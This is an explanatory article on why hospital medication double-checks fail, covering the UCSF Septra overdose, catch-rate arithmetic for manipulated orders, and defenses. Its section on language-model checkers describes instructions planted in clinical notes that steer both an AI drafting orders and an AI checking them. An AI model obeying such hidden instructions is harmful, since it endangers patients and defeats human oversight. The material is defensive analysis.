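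In another experiment, people checked the quality of chemicals in a simulated plant while doing other tasks. When the second person in a pair could see a reliable partner's ratings, they checked much less, and didn't put the effort they saved into their other work. When the ratings were hidden, neither partner checked less. In both versions, pairs found more defects than people working alone, so the second person helped even when they checked less.

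None of these people were nurses, but their work resembles the hospital routine. A nurse can often see that a doctor has signed an order and a pharmacist has verified it. The nurse has good reason to find this reassuring, because approved orders are safer on average. If 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous and the pharmacist stops nine out of ten of those, the nurse sees about 1 dangerous order in 10,000.

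Psychologists have found that people searching for targets such as tumors on X-rays or weapons in luggage miss a larger share when the targets are rare. A pharmacist who catches most bad orders therefore protects patients directly, but may also make the nurse less likely to spot the ones that get through.

A nurse may trust a machine in the same way. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who went to a dispensing cabinet for Dilantin, a seizure drug. The nurse noticed the cabinet's screen didn't match the administration record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, and had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat the next morning.

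Checks overlap less when the checkers know different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A pharmacist and a nurse should therefore make a better pair than two nurses from the same ward, provided each reviews the order before hearing the other's opinion.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

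The 2013 antibiotic overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) passed almost every check a modern hospital has. Robert Wachter, then a senior physician there, later wrote a book around it. The patient, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in the hospital for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic he already took at home.

The error began with a pharmacist's check. The pharmacist asked the doctor to change her original entry so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet (Salber, 2015, *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*). The doctor typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software had kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a boy of about 38.5 kilograms, that came to 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ tablets, which some accounts round to 39.

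Both the doctor and the pharmacist then dismissed warnings about the overdose. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). Seegert's *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports on a talk in which Wachter said that everyone involved saw what they expected to see. The screen showed the number they had agreed on, 160, but with the wrong unit.

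The pharmacist's second look was far from independent, because the pharmacist had just asked for the order, knew what it was supposed to say, and had good reason to think the problem was solved. Someone seeing the order for the first time might have read the unit.

A robot then prepared the drug, which Salber lists among the causes because a pharmacist would otherwise have handled the order. A pharmacist counting out 38 tablets and cutting another in half would have had plenty of time to question the number. The robot sent the tablets to the ward in sealed, barcoded packets, which probably made it look as if somebody had approved the quantity.

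Brooke Levitt, the nurse, was covering on a ward she didn't know well. Her doubts about the dose seem to have ended once the barcode scan matched the order. When Wachter later asked what she had been thinking as she gave the tablets, she said she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills" and then started crying, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016).

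The patient might have objected, since he knew his usual dose. But his mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he too could explain the large number. He discovered the overdose only when he felt its effects. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he became anxious and mildly confused, and told staff he felt "numb all over", before he had the seizure.

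If the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient each independently missed an overdose this large 1 time in 10, all four would miss it 1 time in 10,000. But each had a reason to expect the order to be right, and most of those reasons came from an earlier step in the chain.

Levitt's doubt was the most independent check in the sequence because it came from her own sense of a normal dose rather than from the record. The scan couldn't detect a wrong order, so by the formula it should have made no difference. Instead, it made things worse by reassuring Levitt, the one person close to stopping the dose. Adding a conformity check can therefore weaken a plausibility check.

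Safety experts often compare checks in a row to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an error gets through only where the holes line up. Wachter said hospitals had expected technology to plug some of the holes, but it was also "making new holes". The comparison can mislead people who imagine that the holes are placed at random. In San Francisco, one wrong unit produced matching holes in the order, the packets and the scan.

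The case can't show how often a whole chain of checks fails, because Wachter wrote about this overdose precisely because it got through, and the ones a pharmacist catches don't get books written about them. It does show that an enormous error can get past everyone who checks it. This is bad news for defense against manipulation, because people usually hope that an attacker would have to make subtle changes to avoid being caught.

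### When someone chooses the error

A catch rate is an average over the errors in a study. Accidental errors include many glaring ones, such as a misplaced decimal point or a vial of the wrong drug, and these raise the average. A person who tampers with an order can choose an error that is harder to catch.

Suppose a ward's accidental errors consist of nine wrong vials for every wrong dose. At the detection rates in Douglass's simulation, double checks would find 93% of these errors. If an attacker used only wrong doses, the same nurses would find 33%. Getting back to 93% would take seven double checks in a row, and their failures would have to be independent.

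The made-up example with obvious and hard errors gives a milder version. Pairs found 78% overall but only 56% of the hard half.

Deliberate manipulation also makes the checks more likely to fail together. An accidental error might look odd to the pharmacist, the nurse or the software for unrelated reasons, which gives several separate chances to catch it. An order designed to look ordinary may look ordinary to all of them. If one check misses it, the next is likely to miss it too, so multiplying the individual miss rates would underestimate the chance that every check fails.

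Attackers don't know a ward's catch rates, and many would lack the medical knowledge to judge what a nurse would notice. An order that departs further from normal treatment is usually both more dangerous and easier to spot, so a hospital's extreme-dose limits and experienced staff may push an attacker toward changes that are harder to notice but also less likely to injure anyone.

None of the simulations tested errors chosen specifically to get past the nurses, so nobody knows how far the catch rate would fall with such errors. It could fall a long way, since the chemotherapy nurses in White's study missed every order that was clinically wrong for the patient.

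### Ten harmful orders

Suppose somebody places ten harmful orders, each for a different patient, and the final human check has a 77.7% chance of catching each one, the rate for pairs in the 2026 trial. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%, and on average two of the orders would reach a patient. But staff would almost certainly catch at least one, because the chance of missing all ten is 0.223¹⁰, or about 1 in 3 million.

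The same checks are therefore unlikely to prevent every injury but very likely to reveal that something is wrong. The table repeats the calculation with lower catch rates. The last column assumes that the ten orders come due one after another and that staff hold all the remaining orders as soon as they catch one.

| Chance of catching each order | All ten stopped | At least one caught | Average number reaching patients | Average number if staff hold the rest after the first catch |
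|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.7% (pairs, 2026 trial) | 8% | Over 99.9% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 66.3% (one nurse, 2026 trial) | 1.6% | Over 99.9% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 33% (double check, wrong dose in Douglass) | Under 0.01% | 98% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 9% (single check, wrong dose in Douglass) | Under 0.01% | 61% | 9.1 | 6.2 |

The third row is probably closer to a well-chosen attack than the first. Most of the patients would receive the harmful treatment if staff dealt with each order separately, but a wider search after the first catch could prevent two-thirds of those cases. With a 9% catch rate, even an immediate response would come too late for most patients, and there would be a 39% chance that staff would catch none of the orders.

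These figures all assume that the ten outcomes are independent, so that missing one order doesn't make missing the next more likely. That is doubtful if the same person designed all ten. In the extreme case, the orders all use the same trick, and the staff either catch it every time or never do. A 77.7% catch rate would then mean a 77.7% chance of stopping all ten orders and a 22.3% chance of stopping none. A real campaign would fall somewhere in between, with a higher chance of stopping all ten than the table shows and a lower chance of catching at least one and so being warned.

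The independence assumption is safer if the orders differ and go to wards where different nurses check them. But spreading the orders out makes the catches harder to connect. A nurse on one floor questions a dose, the doctor cancels it, and both assume it was a slip. The next day, the same thing happens on another floor. Each nurse has protected a patient, but neither has a reason to look for the other eight orders.

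Suppose staff reported one in ten of the orders they caught. In the first row of the table, they would catch seven or eight orders on average. It would take at least two reports to reveal a pattern, and the chance of getting that many would be only 18%. One in ten may be too high, since staff in the Australian children's hospitals reported well under 1% of prescribing errors, though they hadn't noticed most of them.

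The same person would still have to receive two reports and suspect tampering, rather than assume that two doctors had been careless. Only one of the 20 nurses in the German simulation considered tampering aloud.

Someone who wants to harm one particular patient needs only one manipulated order. Staff then can't detect a pattern across several intercepted orders, so the patient's safety depends on how likely they are to recognize that one order before giving the dose.

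## What would make the last check more reliable?

A nurse has the best chance of catching a manipulated order when they can compare it with something the attacker hasn't changed, such as the patient's weight on a scale or the prescriber's own account of the dose. Hospitals could also add software that flags unusual orders, give staff regular practice at spotting bad orders, and report suspicious ones they catch to the security team. Some of these measures have worked against accidental errors, but nobody appears to have tested any of them against manipulated orders on a working ward.

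### Evidence from outside the record

One inexpensive step is to make doctors state what each drug is for. A nurse who sees "for sedation during scan" next to a paralyzing drug has a reason to stop, even without knowing the usual dose. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication alerts intercept drug name confusion errors*, studied a Chicago hospital where software asked for a reason when nothing on the patient's problem list explained the drug. In 176 of 127,458 prompts, the doctor dropped the order and chose a drug with a similar name instead. That is about 724 interruptions for each mix-up caught, which is a lot, though each takes only seconds.

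Whoever enters the order answers the prompt for a reason, so a forger can type a believable one. An AI tool that drafts a harmful order can draft the reason too. The reason also doesn't show whether the dose is right, since a blood clot is a reason to give heparin whether the order is for 1,000 or 10,000 units an hour. Stated reasons are most useful when somebody has switched the drug and left the rest of the order unchanged.

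A call to the prescriber is the strongest test for a forged order, provided the nurse reaches the real prescriber. The nurse should get the number from the hospital switchboard, because someone who can change an order may also be able to change the contact details beside it. The nurse should also ask an open question, such as "What rate did you want, and how did you work it out?", so that the doctor has to give a number before hearing the one on the screen. A busy doctor may simply say yes to "Did you want 10,000 units an hour?" The open question is also the only one of the two likely to expose an order that an AI drafted and the doctor signed, though neither helps if the doctor is working from false data.

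Nurses don't have time to call about every order. On a ward with 24 patients who each have ten drug orders a day, a three-minute call about each order would take 12 hours a day. If nurses called only about first doses and large changes to drugs such as heparin, insulin and opioids, there might be ten calls a day, which would take half an hour.

Repeating a measurement at the bedside is the best defense against falsified data. In the German simulation, measuring by hand always gave a normal reading, but few nurses did it. A hospital could require a fresh measurement before certain treatments instead of waiting for the nurse to become suspicious. Weighing a child before a weight-based dose or testing blood sugar before a large dose of insulin takes a few minutes.

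The new measurement is independent only if the nurse reads it from the device itself. If a blood sugar meter sends its result to the record and the nurse reads it there, someone altering results on the way could alter that one too. A second blood sample sent to the same laboratory has the same problem. Portable devices can measure potassium and clotting at the bedside, but they cost money, need regular quality checks and aren't on every ward.

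Dose limits in the pump or the pharmacy do not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. They can stop an extreme dose whether somebody forged the order, falsified the data or steered an AI. How independent they are depends on where the limits and the patient's weight come from. Many pumps receive their drug library over the hospital network, so an attacker with enough access could raise the limit along with the dose. A limit per kilogram also fails if the pump takes a false weight from the record.

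A fixed limit is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the patient's recorded weight. If a hospital blocked heparin above 3,000 units an hour for every adult, the pump would stop the tenfold dose but allow a doubled dose of 2,000 units an hour. It might also occasionally block a very large patient's correct dose. The hospital would need a way to override the limit for such patients, and that override, like any exception to a hard stop, could also let a bad order through.

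| Measure | Most useful against | Shares a source with the order when |
|---|---|---|
| Reason written on the order | A switched drug | The same person or AI tool wrote both |
| Call to the prescriber | A forged order | The doctor rereads the same false data or draft |
| Repeat measurement at the bedside | Falsified data | The nurse reads the new result in the record |
| Separate dose limits | Extreme doses of any origin | The limit or the weight comes over the compromised network |

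### Software that flags unusual orders

Ordinary warning software applies fixed rules, such as a maximum dose. Newer software learns what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients and flags orders that don't fit. *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events by application of a probabilistic, machine-learning based clinical decision support system* (Segal, Segev and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of such a system at an Israeli hospital. The system flagged only 0.4% of drug orders. Reviewers judged 85% of the warnings valid, and doctors changed the treatment after 43% of them, which is far better than the results for most interaction warnings.

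About 60% of the warnings came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, usually because the patient's condition had changed. Software that keeps checking orders could also detect when somebody alters one after the pharmacist's review, which the usual sequence of checks does not cover.

The study doesn't show how many dangerous orders the software missed. The software should be good at catching a tenfold dose of heparin, which hardly any patient receives, but worse at catching a normal dose of a common drug that is dangerous for a particular patient. If somebody has falsified the diagnosis or the kidney tests, the software will compare the patient with the wrong group, and the harmful order may look typical.

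Software can also check how an order was entered. It could flag orders placed under a doctor's login on a ward where that doctor has never worked, orders from a computer in another building, or changes to three patients' insulin within a minute. Many hospitals already use similar software to find employees who look at records without a good reason. Checking orders this way might have flagged the altered ones in Pittsburgh, where a former graduate nurse used a resident's login. It would not help with a signed AI draft, because the right doctor signed it in the usual place.

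Combining the two kinds of software greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 1 order in a million is forged and the prescribing software flags 0.4% of all orders, including the forged one. About 1 in 4,000 flagged orders would then be forged. Suppose also that 1% of orders come from an unusual login or place, regardless of whether the dose is unusual. Only about 40 genuine orders in a million would be unusual in both ways. If the forged order is too, about 1 in 41 of the remaining alarms would be real, and a security team could investigate that many.

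The two kinds of oddity often occur together. A doctor covering an unfamiliar ward at night will use unfamiliar computers and may treat unusually sick patients. The real number of false alarms would therefore be higher. An attacker who used the doctor's normal workstation would also set off only one of the two alarms.

### A language model as the second checker

A language model can read the doctor's notes and the nurses' handover as well as the order, so it can attempt a plausibility check that a barcode scanner can't. The largest test so far is probably *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), in which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built with a model from OpenAI. The tool read the clinician's notes and plan during the visit and interrupted only for serious concerns.

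The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterward. The error reductions are good evidence that a model can improve ordinary prescribing, but they were modest, and the clinicians were not facing orders designed to look normal.

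Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted 91 hospital drug errors in 40 written cases from 16 specialties. In their study, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties*, pharmacists working with a model found 61% of the errors. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were about one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists working alone. Newer models would probably do better, but the pharmacists and the model still missed 39% of the errors, even though the patient records were true.

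*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Amazon's pharmacy that helps turn a doctor's instructions into the directions on the label. Near misses fell by 33%. But the system mainly checks that the label conforms to the prescription, so a correctly written label for a forged prescription would pass.

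A hospital buying an AI checker should therefore ask which errors it has been tested on. A checker that scores well on label mistakes or missing allergies may still miss a dose that is wrong only for the patient receiving it.

### If someone can steer the checker

The model's ability to read free text is also its main weakness. A planted instruction that steers the tool drafting an order may also steer the model checking it, since both read the same notes. In the thalidomide test, large models from three companies nearly all gave the dangerous recommendation, so using a checker from another company wouldn't have helped much.

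A second model provides reassurance but no protection if it fails on the same hidden instructions as the first. A false patient weight or test result can also mislead both models, even when they work properly and there are no hidden instructions.

Hospitals could limit the damage by giving the checker only the drug, dose, route, age, weight and recent test results, with the weight and results taken directly from the scale and laboratory where possible. Without free text, an attacker would have almost nowhere to hide an instruction. But the checker would lose the notes, which often explain why an odd dose is right, so it would raise more false alarms and would no longer notice when a note contradicted the order.

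It would also help if the checker could only hold orders for a person to review. An attacker who manipulated it could then stop it from holding a bad order, but couldn't use it to approve one. The pharmacist and nurse would be no worse off than before, as long as they hadn't come to rely on it. A green tick on the screen would encourage them to rely on it, much as the matching barcode reassured Brooke Levitt. Showing only warnings would be safer, although staff may come to read a blank screen as approval too.

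An attacker could instead make the checker hold hundreds of correct orders. Patients might wait for urgent drugs, and staff would soon release orders without reading the warnings. A hospital needs a quick way to switch the checker off and someone with the authority to do it at night.

Simple rules are harder to manipulate than a language model, because a program that compares a dose with a fixed table doesn't follow instructions hidden in a note. The most robust check would probably keep the fixed limits and add the model for cases they don't cover.

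### Practice with planted errors

Airport security uses threat image projection to keep screeners alert for threats they almost never see. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When screeners press a button to report the threat, they learn immediately that it was fake. The software also notifies them if they miss it. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see enough threats to keep expecting them.

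People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The images hadn't changed, so expectation probably explains most of the difference.

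Judging a dose is a different task from finding a shape in a picture, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for nurses checking orders. But the effect is another reason to expect lower detection rates on a ward than in a simulation.

The mammogram study was safe because a planted X-ray leads to no treatment, but a planted drug order is for a real patient. A ward that gives 500 doses a day and plants one bad order for every 1,000 doses would plant about 182 a year. If nurses caught 66.3% of them, as nurses working alone did in the 2026 trial, about 61 would get as far as the patient, and another safeguard would have to stop every one before the drug was given.

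An observer at the bedside could stop a nurse from giving the dose during a test, as in the telephone experiment of the 1960s, but a hospital can't station observers everywhere. Software could block the dose when the nurse scans it, but not if the nurse skips the scan. Sorting out the test may also delay the patient's real treatment.

Live tests have two other drawbacks. A nurse who finds a strange order may assume it is another test and delay reporting a real attack. The hospital would also have to build a tool for putting false orders into live records, which would be useful to an attacker.

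Practice away from patients could make the last check more reliable. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to make people more careful about rare targets failed. People did better at finding rare targets after a short burst of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. The researchers concluded that rarity makes people more ready to answer "nothing there" rather than less able to see the target.

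A ward could copy this by showing each nurse five orders for invented patients at the start of a shift, two or three of them harmful, and giving the answers immediately afterward. The examples should include harmful orders that match the drug and the wristband, because nurses in simulations miss these. The practice would take five minutes, less than 1% of a 12-hour shift. If it works as it did in the laboratory, nurses will also question more correct orders, so doctors can expect more calls.

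In the Leapfrog Group's test of order-entry software, hospital staff enter dangerous orders for invented patients to see whether the computer warns them. A hospital could use some of the same orders to test its pharmacists and nurses.

### Telling the security team

When a nurse catches a bad order, the doctor usually corrects it and no one looks into it further. If anyone files a report, it goes to people who study medication mistakes. They will look for causes such as a confusing menu or a tired doctor, and may never ask who entered the order.

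It would help if the incident form also asked whether the prescriber recognized the order as theirs. The form could automatically send any "no" to the security team, along with the time, the login and the computer. This would detect forged orders. To detect falsified data, the form would have to ask whether a new measurement contradicted the record. For AI drafts, it would have to ask whether the doctor could explain the dose.

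Staff report so few prescribing errors that forms alone won't be enough, but the record can supply some of the missing information. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) searched for orders that a doctor had canceled within ten minutes and then placed for another patient shortly afterward. When they telephoned the doctors, about three-quarters of these orders turned out to be real wrong-patient mistakes.

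A similar search could find orders that doctors canceled soon after a nurse or pharmacist called. Most would be ordinary mistakes, but grouping the orders by login, computer and drug could show that two wards had canceled similar orders on consecutive days.

A doctor's denial of having written an order is stronger evidence of forgery than it may seem. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the wrong orders staff catch is forged. Suppose also that doctors deny writing 95% of the forged orders, and 2% of the honest mistakes because they have forgotten or a colleague used their login. One denial then raises the chance of forgery from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22. A second denial involving the same login raises it to about 69%, provided the two would otherwise be unrelated accidents.

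These numbers are made up, but they suggest that one denied order justifies calling security and spending ten minutes checking the log of changes, but not shutting down the hospital's records.

### When should a unit stop trusting the record?

Hospitals have detailed plans for cyberattacks, but the plans mostly begin after someone has recognized an attack. The *Incident Response Guide*, a checklist from California's Emergency Medical Services Authority (EMSA), tells the incident commander to assess data integrity within the first two hours. It also tells staff to identify which systems are affected, including records, monitors, the pharmacy and the laboratory. The checklist has no step for a nurse or pharmacist to report a suspicious order.

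A hospital could fill that gap with a series of limited responses, so that staff who catch a suspicious order don't have to choose between ignoring the problem and no longer using the computers.

| What staff find | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor recognizes the order and can explain the mistake | Correct it and report it as usual | A few minutes |
| The doctor denies the order, or a bedside measurement contradicts the record | Hold the treatment, call security and check the log | Someone in security on call day and night |
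| The same thing happens with a second patient | Confirm high-alert drugs outside the record throughout the unit | Slower treatment and many calls |
| The log shows unexplained changes to several patients' records | Use the last trustworthy copy of the record and write new orders on paper | Loss of nearly all computer checks |

The second response should also cover other orders from the same login, even if they look normal. The third could begin before anyone has proved tampering, because weighing patients and calling doctors does little harm if the alarm is false. The hospital should decide in advance who can authorize the fourth, since a charge nurse at 3 a.m. may otherwise spend an hour looking for permission.

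Going back to paper takes a lot of work. California EMSA tells hospitals to prepare for downtime of four weeks or longer, record drugs by hand, and consider putting pharmacists on the wards to speed up dispensing and avoid errors. It also suggests "downtime coaches" to help staff with unfamiliar forms. Afterward, someone has to reconcile the handwritten notes with the restored record.

Staff also lose dose warnings, allergy warnings and barcode scanning. Copying orders by hand brings back copying errors, and many nurses have never worked a whole shift on paper.

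*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated the effects of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computer systems and demand money. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week. Among Medicare patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. A hospital that switches to paper deliberately should do better, since it can choose when to switch and may still be able to look up old results. But on these figures, shutting down a whole hospital's computers over one strange heparin order could easily kill more patients than the order would.

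Paper also doesn't remove false data entered earlier. If staff print the medication list after a forger has changed it, the printed list will be false and will no longer get corrected. The hospital needs a copy from before the tampering, and working out when the tampering happened may take days. Until then, the most reliable sources are the patient, the family, the pharmacy's own dispensing history and the staff who cared for the patient the day before.

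### What regulators expect of human review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some software that advises clinicians onto the market without regulating it as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the current version, issued on January 29. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's judgment rather than replace it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

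The FDA warns about automation bias in the guidance. It won't accept software for urgent decisions under the fourth criterion, because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the advice, so a system that recommends hourly doses for a patient in septic shock would probably remain a regulated device. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A doctor on a crowded ward may have only seconds to make a decision that isn't urgent.

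The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on how often professionals catch bad advice. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by plainly describing the software's purpose, data and testing. "In some cases", developers may also need to test whether people can use this information, but the guidance sets no minimum detection rate. Clinicians override most drug-interaction warnings, which are among the FDA's examples of software that can qualify.

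One FDA recommendation, that the software tell the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected information, would help with falsified data. Such a warning could expose a weight of 600 kilograms, but probably not a weight of 60 kilograms for a child who weighs 20, unless the software compares it with the child's age or last weight.

The guidance also concerns the professional who uses the software, who for an AI-drafted order is the doctor. Even if the doctor gets a clear explanation of the dose, the nurse who gives it may see only the signed order.

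The European Union requires more for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The people assigned to oversight must be able to detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

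Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since a course on using AI didn't protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from the chatbot's errors. A warning in the manual also won't give a nurse with seven patients more time to check each order. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

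None of this applies to hospitals yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed most of the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for stand-alone systems in listed fields and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date will probably apply to most AI that recommends treatment.

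Developers are also waiting for technical standards that would give them an accepted way to show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Regulators could use the delay to require evidence of how often people catch planted errors. Without that evidence, a developer might satisfy Article 14 on paper with a screen that lets a person intervene, even if people rarely do so when they should.

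### Protecting a nurse who disagrees

A nurse who catches a bad order still has to be willing to refuse it. California's AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep their independent professional judgment when they use AI advice. The law covers AI that makes predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as letting doctors "make the final call", but the announcement also covers other licensed providers.

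A second bill, AB 2575, would have given health workers more specific protection. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, said nurses had told her that managers expected them to follow the AI. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, she says workers get blamed if they follow bad advice and "risk retaliation" if they override it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill would have banned employers from punishing workers solely for overriding AI advice or relying on it. It would also have let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

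The bill would also have stopped a developer or hospital sued over harmful AI advice from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the advice relieved it of responsibility. That argument assumes that health workers catch errors reliably enough to be held responsible for missing them, which is hard to justify when nurses miss most wrong doses in simulations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards, and he didn't mention the part about legal responsibility. Committee members at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) worried that the ban on retaliation might shield workers from professional accountability. This concern is fair because an override can be a mistake, and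 a nurse who wrongly withholds heparin can cause a stroke.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a similar federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), which went to a Senate committee.

Even AB 2575 might not have covered a bedside nurse. It protected workers who overrode an AI system's output, but once a doctor signs an AI's draft, a nurse who refuses the dose is refusing a doctor's order. A hospital can close this gap in its own rules by promising not to punish a nurse who holds any doubtful order long enough to check it with the prescriber.
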